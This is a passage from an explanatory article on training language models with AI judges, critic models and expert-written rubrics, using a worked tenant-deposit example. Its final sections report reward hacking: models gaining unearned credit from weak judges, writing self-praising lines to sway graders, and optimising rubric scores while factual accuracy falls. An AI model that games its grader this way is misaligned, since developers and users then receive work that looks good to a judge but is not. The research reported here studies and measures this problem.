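| PaLM 2 Large | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Nobody (starting model) | – | – | 64% |

When evaluators compared a model trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback, they preferred the first model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so there was no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that AI comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

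The advantage on harmlessness is harder to interpret. The human choices came from Anthropic's early data collection, which also supplied the human choices used to train the rival chatbot in *Constitutional AI*. Both results may partly reflect weaknesses in that data, so they are not independent evidence that AI models judge harm better than people do.

PaLM 2 agreed with the human choices on at most 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's project. However, they tested PaLM 2 only on summary pairs where the human rater was highly confident, while the human figures also cover closer pairs.

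A judge that disagrees with people about helpfulness three times in ten can still train an equally good model because random errors largely cancel out, as they did in OpenAI's summary project. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, yet 68% of the time people preferred summaries from a model trained on its choices to those from the starting model. Consistent errors, such as favoring a response because it comes first or second, don't cancel out. This bias was strongest in the smaller models. To counter it, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts.

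They also tried a version without a reward model, in which the AI judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The final score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so equal probabilities for 7 and 8 would give 7.5. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained the usual way, with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on older responses becomes less accurate as the model being trained changes, while the judge rates the current responses directly.

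For helpful dialogue, the starting model also served as the judge, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognise a better reply more reliably than it can write one. But if it has wrongly learned that every US state has a 30-day deadline for deposits, judging its own replies won't correct the error.

### Sending some pairs to people

*Constitutional AI* divided the rating work by subject, with a model judging harmlessness and people judging helpfulness. A developer can also choose a person or a model for each pair of responses, which is called routing. The aim is to pay people only for the comparisons where their judgment improves the data most, and the AI judge's uncertainty could help identify them.

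Suppose an AI judge compares 1,000 pairs and matches a human rater's choice on 78% of them. In an invented split, its confidence is high on 700 pairs, where it matches the rater 88% of the time, and low on the other 300, where it matches 55% of the time. The developer can afford human verdicts on 300 pairs.

| Pairs sent to people | AI choices people would change | Disagreements left |
|---|---|---|
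| 300 at random | About 66 | About 153 |
| The 300 the AI judge is unsure about | 135 | 84 |

Routing doubles the number of changes for the same money. The judge was confident in all 84 remaining disagreements, so no one would review them. If the judge consistently gets one kind of case wrong, many of its errors will be among those 84. A developer could check for this by sending people a small random sample of the confident verdicts. The gain may also be smaller than it appears, because people disagree with one another most on close pairs, and a second rater might reverse many of the 135 changes.

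Routing by confidence also requires a judge whose confidence matches how often it is right. The feedback model in *Constitutional AI* gave reasonably accurate probabilities when it answered directly, but after step-by-step reasoning it was nearly certain of every answer, so routing by its confidence would have sent almost no cases to people.

Simply adding human comparisons to AI ones may not help. When Lee and colleagues combined the two, they got no better results than with human comparisons alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes research on using a small set of good human comparisons with a large, biased set of AI ones. For example, if people and the AI judge compared the same few hundred pairs, and the judge chose the longer response much more often than people did, the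 developer could estimate that bias and correct for it in the judge's other comparisons.

### An AI critic for the human rater

A developer can also have a model point out possible errors and leave the final judgment to a person. OpenAI tested this on computer code, where mistakes are easy to miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them.

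To train a critic, the researchers needed answers with known mistakes. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they used to train the critic. Critiques were easier to judge when the contractors knew where the bug was. Contractors agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those critiques did much worse.

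The contractors who reviewed code for comparison came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' Python programming experience and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved.

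CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms, including invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than reviews written without help. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

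A developer can choose how many false alarms to accept. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each answer and selected the one with the highest score, which was its reward plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set. For the same reason, they never tested whether training on critic-assisted ratings improves a chatbot. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

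The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique could also sway a reviewer. Even so, the critic helped to choose which answers to recheck, as reviewers found more real problems and fewer invented ones when the researchers put the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first.

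### What developers still pay people for

Comparisons made by AI models are now a standard source of training data, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. According to Lambert, developers first used AI judges to get comparisons more cheaply, then to test models, and more recently to apply rubrics during reinforcement learning.

Developers have also kept hiring people, especially for work that requires expertise or, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, working out what a user wants.

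The main arguments for AI judges are cost and consistency. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends them for tasks where human judgments are scarce, expensive or inconsistent. An AI judge can apply the same instructions to a million pairs without fatigue. The head-to-head tests suggest that AI judges are good enough for summaries and everyday conversation, at least if the standard is what ordinary raters prefer.

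The argument against AI judges is that they may have learned the same mistakes as the models they judge. If both have wrongly learned that all US landlords have 30 days to return a deposit, the judge will prefer a response that says so. A housing lawyer would catch the mistake, though other human raters might not. Despite their results, Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they consider trained human experts the gold standard. They also warn that a chatbot can pick up and amplify the judge's biases.

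A chatbot may also learn to get high ratings from an AI grader rather than to serve the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, and it doesn't show that AI grading during training caused the behaviour.

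### Choosing between research proposals

Summaries and everyday conversation are fairly easy to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on the harder task of predicting which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. No program can check the answer, and finding out which project would have been more useful could take years.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

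Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise this rate, but it rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores supported the same choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

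The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the experts 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of them clearly beat chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses could easily score 40% or 60%. The estimate for humans is also uncertain, and it applies to clear cases rather than research proposals in general, since the researchers had barely agreed on the unfiltered pairs. But the models did much worse than the humans on the same clear cases.

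Some of the models' errors look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, even though they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest, but no other model benefited consistently.

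Another difficulty is that the experts disagree with each other. Recordings of their discussions showed that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, a mistake an AI judge might avoid. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from differences over how to weigh importance, practicality and novelty. In the last two cases, there may be no agreed verdict for a judge model to learn.

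AI models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The model could learn from the results of its bad ideas, whereas the judges in *TASTE* had only the text of two proposals.

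In a comment on the *TASTE* post, one of its creators makes a similar distinction and adds that tests based on clear measurements are easier to build and expand than those based on human preferences. Baig and colleagues expect that measuring models' judgment in AI safety research will probably still need human data. They paid their ten researchers professional rates.

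## 2024 to 2026: writing rubrics

In *Constitutional AI*, written principles affected the reward only through an AI model's comparisons. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) did not use such comparisons. Shan and Shao describe these rewards as plain-language rules that a developer can combine and use directly as a reward, for example in safety training.

By then, reinforcement learning had begun to work very well in subjects where a program can check the answer. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, cites OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 as examples. These models improved at maths and programming by trying many solutions and learning from the ones that worked. No program can check a legal brief or a consultant's report this way.

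Developers could still ask people which of two briefs they preferred, but according to the article this is a crude signal. A model may learn to tell users they have made an excellent point before it learns to check facts. Even when specialists do the comparing, the responses often come to sound more expert without becoming reliable. So developers began paying thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals, through vendors such as Mercor and Surge, to describe in detail what good work contains.

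Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explains the demand in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025. He distinguishes material that a model reads and learns from, such as a curriculum, from material that measures success, such as a rubric or a test for code. He considers the second kind more valuable because the model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from each score, while a demonstration contains only one good answer.

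General rules aren't enough on their own. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) gave AI judges doctors' criteria at several levels of detail and had them choose between a good and a bad response to a medical question. The judges chose best with criteria written for that question. When they used five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, both responses often passed and tied. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because a model produced the bad responses by following criteria meant for unrelated questions, and that kind of fault is easy to detect with a question-specific rubric.

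### A housing lawyer writes a rubric

Projects organise the work differently, but most of these steps are common. Suppose a vendor hires a housing lawyer, who first needs a prompt that the model handles badly. Foody says he wants tests that models fail and that correspond to valuable work. For one set of tests, Mercor surveyed hundreds of professionals about how they spent their time, then had them write prompts and rubrics for those activities.

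The lawyer tries several questions about deposits, and the model answers them well. Then the lawyer writes one with a complication:

> My landlord kept my $1,200 deposit, $900 for a new carpet and $300 for cleaning. The lease lets him charge $300 if I don't hire a professional cleaner, and I didn't. The carpet was eight years old and already worn when I moved in. I have photos. Write him a letter to get my money back.

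The model writes a confident letter demanding all $1,200. It has done what the tenant seemed to want and overlooked the lease.

The lawyer now writes an ideal response. On the Mercor project that Katya described, this step also came before the rubric.

> Please return the $900 you deducted for the carpet. It was eight years old, and my photos show that it was already worn when I moved in. I accept the $300 cleaning charge. Please reply by March 15.

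The next step is to turn the qualities of this letter into criteria. The lawyer's first attempt is "The letter makes a convincing case for the right amount." This has two faults. A letter could ask for the right amount and argue badly, so a single yes or no would hide which half failed. It also relies on information that the judge model may not have. In Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, which describes a system for writing rubrics automatically, the judge sees the response and one criterion but not the prompt, so it couldn't work out what the right amount was. Their guide to writing criteria asks for a clear condition for passing, a single requirement, and no reliance on other criteria or outside information. The lawyer splits the sentence in two:

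- The letter asks the landlord to return the $900 charged for the carpet.
- The letter cites the carpet's age or photos of its earlier condition as evidence that the tenant did not cause the wear.

The second criterion allows two kinds of evidence because a good letter might use either. Criteria copied too closely from the ideal response would penalise other good letters. To avoid a similar problem in *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write criteria from the prompt alone, before they saw any of the responses to be judged. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. Some cover requirements that the user never stated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly visitors.

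A criterion can also use a scale, but judge models may apply scales less exactly than yes-or-no questions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a judge model on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The judge gave the expected verdict 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four scales for qualities such as helpfulness, it gave the exact grade expected only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. The test can't establish that yes-or-no questions are more reliable in general, because it included only one and because a scale has more possible wrong answers.

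After listing what the letter should contain, the lawyer adds a penalty for something it should not contain: "The letter says that the $300 cleaning charge breaks the lease." Penalties are easy to word the wrong way round. The judge only reports whether the sentence describes the letter, and if it does, the negative weight takes points away. If the lawyer wrote "The letter does not say that the cleaning charge breaks the lease" and kept the negative weight, every correct letter would lose points.

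The lawyer also sets the weights. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5 for a critical requirement, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. Other rubrics allow any whole number, and the lawyer settles on these:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks for the $900 carpet charge back | +5 |
| Cites the carpet's age or earlier condition as evidence | +3 |
| Gives a date by which the landlord should reply | +2 |
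| Says that the cleaning charge breaks the lease | −4 |

### Trying it out, then sending it for review

A rubric can look sensible and still fail to separate good responses from bad ones. The lawyer therefore has several models answer the prompt and applies the rubric to their letters. If every letter passes a criterion, such as "mentions the deposit", that criterion only adds to the work of judging.

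Tkachenko and colleagues turn this trial into a number. They collect five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, have a judge check each response three times, and calculate:

> edge = share of stronger-model checks passed − share of weaker-model checks passed

If the stronger model's letters pass the evidence criterion in 12 of 15 checks and the weaker model's in 3 of 9, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. A clearly negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing, because the weaker model passes more often, so their system deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. This test assumes that the stronger model's responses are better, which is usually safe when the models are far apart in ability. But it could delete a good criterion that penalizes a fault more common in stronger models.

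The system also looks for missing criteria. One model writes a deliberately bad response that the rubric may fail to catch, and a second model, which sees only the prompt and the response, lists the faults. A person could test the lawyer's rubric the same way. A letter that meets all three positive criteria but calls the landlord a thief would get full marks, so the lawyer might add a penalty for insults.

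Finally, someone else checks the rubric. For *RubricBench*, two people independently wrote a rubric for each prompt. A senior reviewer then merged the two, keeping only the criteria on which they agreed and removing anything subjective or unnecessary. Commercial review can be more hurried. In Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes typing rubrics into an online spreadsheet, then waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

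Keeping only what everyone agrees on can leave out unusual cases. Foody told Conversations with Tyler that Mercor wants to capture these too, so it wants the poets it hires to judge poems to agree to some degree but not too much. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, raised a more basic objection, citing Kant's view that taste is what no rubric can capture. Foody replied that in such cases people with good taste could compare two responses instead. Zhang and colleagues also concede that yes-or-no questions may miss part of what makes creative writing good.

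### From ticks to a reward

The judge's verdicts still have to become a single number. Each response earns the weights of the criteria that describe it, including any negative ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, use a formula that puts this total on a scale from 0 to 1:

> score = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

For the lawyer's rubric, the highest possible total is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 and the lowest is −4, so the denominator is 14.

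Suppose the model writes two new letters. Response E asks for the $900 and cites the photos, but it also accuses the landlord of breaking the lease by charging for cleaning. It meets the first two criteria and gets the penalty, so its total is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 and its score is (4 + 4) / 14 = 0.57. Response F only asks for the $900, so its total is 5 and its score is (5 + 4) / 14 = 0.64.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations and rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025, divides a response's points by the sum of the positive weights only. Under that rule, E scores 4/10 and F scores 5/10. The table adds two extreme cases.

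| Response | Total | Scale from 0 to 1 | HealthBench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: meets the first criterion | 5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| E: meets the first two, incurs the penalty | 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| A reply that has nothing to do with the landlord | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A letter that only attacks the cleaning charge | −4 | 0 | −0.40 |

The responses rank in the same order in both columns, but a useless reply scores 0.29 on the first scale for avoiding a mistake and zero under HealthBench's rule. The zero is easier to interpret. Like HealthBench, Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the positive weights, but they raise any negative result to zero. The last two responses would then tie, so the model would get the same reward for making a false accusation as for saying nothing useful.

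F beats E only because of the weights the lawyer chose. With a penalty of 2, E would total 6 and win. With a penalty of 3, the letters would tie. A tenant might well prefer E with one sentence deleted to F, which gives the landlord no reason to pay. In *Feeding the machine*, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, makes a related objection that reinforcement learning needs one reward and isn't good at finding solutions when several conflicting values matter. A rubric's weights set how much giving evidence counts relative to avoiding false claims. The two still conflict, but a reviewer can at least see the weights and dispute them.

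Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on such scores. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training compares each response's score with the group's average. If four letters score 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 under HealthBench's rule, the average is 0.50, so training makes the last letter more likely and the first two less likely, and leaves the third about the same. The standard version then divides these differences by the spread of the scores. After this step, the two formulas in the table give the same result, because one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Raising negative scores to zero can still change the result.

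This explains why the lawyer had to find a prompt that the model fails. If all the letters got full marks, or all scored zero, each score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing. Rubrics have an advantage over pass-or-fail grading because a model that never writes a perfect letter can still learn from the difference between a score of 0.40 and one of 0.70.

If the judge assesses each criterion separately, eight letters and four criteria require 32 verdicts for a single prompt, and 15 criteria would require 120. Rao and Callison-Burch still recommend separate verdicts, because when a judge considers all the criteria at once, its assessment of one may affect the others. The same thing happened to the crowdworkers who reported extra factual errors in irrelevant responses.

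### Ten hours for one rubric

Rubric writers said in *Feeding the machine* that refining a single rubric often takes 10 hours or more, and that a rubric may have more than a dozen criteria. People in the data industry say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, with millions of criteria in total. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 people. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different people and may not describe the same kind of rubric.

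Rubrics are numerous partly because they cover a profession systematically. Foody told The Verge that rubrics for consulting would begin with a list of the industries consultants serve, then the types of consulting in each industry, then the types of report within each type of consulting. Computer tasks also need rubrics for their intermediate steps. Sending an email, for example, involves opening a browser, starting a message and typing it, and an engineering executive at Scale AI said that checking only whether the email arrived is not enough.

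Developers keep most of their rubrics secret, but HealthBench shows what such rubrics look like. It contains nearly 50,000 criteria, and according to Tkachenko and colleagues, datasets like it can require hundreds of physicians. For a prompt about an unresponsive neighbour, a response gains points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The rubric for that prompt has 16 more criteria.

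Physicians also wrote responses to HealthBench's prompts, but these do not score highly under the physicians' own rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed this and decided not to treat the responses as ideal answers. In Dhole's test, a judge model gave them an average score of only 0.37. The judge may have been too strict, but a simpler explanation is that a doctor answering a question writes what seems most useful, while a doctor writing a rubric lists everything a response could usefully include. A model trained on such a list may learn to be more thorough than a doctor would be, whether or not the patient wants that. A worker who writes both the ideal response and the rubric can catch this mismatch early by checking whether the response gets full marks.

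### Training on the scores

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with a separate rubric for each prompt. It either added up the weighted verdicts or let the judge decide how to weigh them. According to Dhole, this gave better results than using a single overall score as the reward.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that their system had written. They scored its responses to 500 other prompts with the physicians' rubrics. Training raised the model's score by 20.5%, from roughly 0.61 to 0.73. A copy trained on rubrics from the best rival system reached about 0.70.

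The judge model that scored the final responses had also supplied the rewards in training, so the trained model might have learned to produce whatever that judge scored highly. The researchers therefore had two other judges rescore the responses, and the advantage over the rival system remained. But they did not train a third copy on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would lose by replacing the physicians. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, which makes the task easier than answering patients in general.

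### Can a model write its own rubric?

Automating rubric writing is appealing because each rubric takes 10 hours to write. *RubricBench* tests this automation with 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen a winner. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked hard pairs, including many in which the losing response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Each judge model chose a winner without a rubric, then with a rubric it had written, and then with one written by people.

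| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven models tested, human rubrics raised accuracy by an average of about 26 percentage points compared with the models' own rubrics. The judge and the checking procedure stayed the same, so the difference came from the criteria. Even with human rubrics, the judges made mistakes, sometimes choosing a response they had found to fail an essential requirement.

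Using more computing to combine more of its own rubrics did not improve Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, which stayed at around 57%. With two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, it reached 75.4%. The models' rubrics often had more than 13 criteria, but they missed about half or more of those in the human rubrics. They also contained more requirements that were strict but unnecessary.

Two cases show how this reverses a verdict. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed a rate of 3% beat one that asked. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric rewarded a response that admitted this and handled a limited set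 of queries. The model's rubric required the program to handle "all cases" and rewarded a response that falsely claimed it did.

The tenant's original question has the same problem. Response B included a question about which state the tenant lives in, while Response A gave a national deadline. A rubric with the criterion "gives the deadline for returning the deposit" would favour A. A model that fails to account for the missing state in its answer is likely to make the same mistake in its rubric.

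A developer training on ordinary prompts would probably lose less than 26 points by using model-written rubrics, because *RubricBench* leaves out the easy pairs in which almost any sensible rubric would pick the better response. Model-written rubrics did worst on safety. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response only 25% to 29% of the time with them, compared with about 90% with human rubrics, because the models seldom included a requirement to refuse.

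Later systems try to find the missing criteria without asking a person. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model draft five rubrics, keep the one whose criteria best separate stronger from weaker responses, and add and delete criteria using the trials described above. To measure progress, they ranked eight models' responses to each prompt under the automatic rubric and under an expert's rubric, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

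| Stage | Correlation with the expert ranking | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A single draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After deleting misleading ones | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | – |

Choosing among drafts hardly helped. Most of the first round's gain came from searching for faults and omissions in new responses and from deleting bad criteria, which suggests that a rubric improves mainly when it is tested against actual responses. The best rival system reached 0.393.

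Chen and colleagues train a model to write better rubrics. The model writes eight rubrics for the same prompt. Another model writes a response to fit each rubric, and each response is then scored against all eight. A rubric earns a high reward if the response written for it also scores well under the others. For the landlord's letter, a rubric that covered only politeness would produce a courteous letter that probably omits the $900, so the letter would score worse under the other rubrics. This stage needs no human judgments. Smaller rewards favour rubrics that separate the responses and avoid repetition, but most of the improvement came from the main reward.

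On 700 prompts from medicine, finance, law and research, rankings from the largest GenRubric model, with 14 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.457 with rankings from expert rubrics. The correlation was 0.434 for GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model. But the method rewards agreement among rubrics from one model, and eight rubrics can all omit the same point. If none of them covers the possibility that the landlord may be entitled to the cleaning charge, a letter demanding $1,200 can score well under all eight.

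The automatic rubrics also break some of the rules for human authors. A sample rubric that Chen and colleagues published for an essay on the Taj Mahal and carbon dating has 13 criteria. One covers how radioactive carbon forms, how it decays, how scientists measure it and how they convert the result to calendar years. A judge that can answer only yes or no can't give partial credit to an essay that explains three of the four.

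Neither system is close to reproducing expert rankings, though two experts would not write identical rubrics either. Agreement is even lower among good responses. When Chen and colleagues looked only at the three responses per prompt that scored highest on the expert rubric, the best correlation was 0.209. This matters for training because more of a model's responses will be good as it improves.

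The hard pairs in *RubricBench* remain difficult too. When Tkachenko and colleagues tested their system on them, it picked the human choice 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs for which the rubric gave clearly different scores. They used GPT-5.1 to write the rubrics, and newer models may do better. Still, a more elaborate procedure did not come near the 82.9% that GPT-5.1 had reached as a judge with human rubrics.

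Several results suggest that a small amount of human input can greatly improve model-written rubrics. Dhole found that a model wrote rubrics closer to those of physicians when it was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions. In *RubricBench*, the automatic method that recovered the most human criteria started from general criteria chosen by people. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatic rubrics, which they expect to take far less time than writing from scratch. They work for Handshake AI, a vendor that sells experts' work and so stands to benefit from this advice, but the *RubricBench* cases give an independent reason to follow it. The housing lawyer could probably let a model draft the criteria about the carpet and the reply date, but would still need to read the lease and notice that the tenant owes the $300.

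## 2025 and 2026: how models exploit rubrics

A model can raise its score on the housing lawyer's rubric without writing better letters. It can get credit it hasn't earned, because a judge model may wrongly tick the criterion about the carpet's age when a letter says only that the carpet "was past its best". It can also exploit something important that the rubric leaves out, even if the judge makes no mistakes. For example, nothing in the lawyer's four lines stops the model from adding three pages on the history of deposit law.

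### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the vendor Scale AI measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge that supplied the rewards. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run. A panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

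The rubrics came from an existing collection written by AI models. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, a model drafts criteria while looking at a sample response and some general principles. A second step merges drafts from several models. Finally, a model studies two very good responses and adds criteria for what makes a response exceptional. Medical prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each.

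Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

> exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. If one panel model accepts that criterion, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

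| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

So with the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was for things that, according to the panel, the model hadn't done. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, fit this pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

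On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, against 92% for the strong judge. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts on other responses, the weak judge scored about 75 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, while the strong judge and the panel members all scored about 80. This gap of a few points on ordinary responses became large once a model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its 15% to 28% may reflect disagreement between similarly accurate judges rather than error.

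Consulting three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. In the runs with the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38 without the rubric, so much of what the model lacked was knowledge of which points the rubric required.

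### Half-met, unstated and loosely matched

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the judges had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria. A smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The criteria and responses below are invented examples.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response the judge might credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a half-met criterion | 36.0% | Asks for the $900 back and gives a date for a reply | "Please return the $900 as soon as you can." |
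| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Says that the carpet was eight years old | "The carpet had plainly reached the end of its life." |
| Accepts a loose match on the topic | 29.4% | Says that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear | "Landlords and tenants often disagree about ordinary wear." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The most common error was passing a criterion that was only partly met, even though the judge had instructions to fail a criterion if any part was missing.

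Those instructions also contained an exception that rubric writers could easily overlook. If a criterion says "such as", "for example" or "including", a response needs only one of the listed items to meet it. A lawyer who writes "cites evidence, including the photos and the carpet's age" may want both, but this judge would give full credit for the photos alone.

A model can also persuade the judge by praising its own response. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier training runs in which models learned to write lines like "The following advice is the most relevant", which often worked. In ordinary training the judge has several such weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement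 Learning*, therefore deliberately gave a judge known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

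| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

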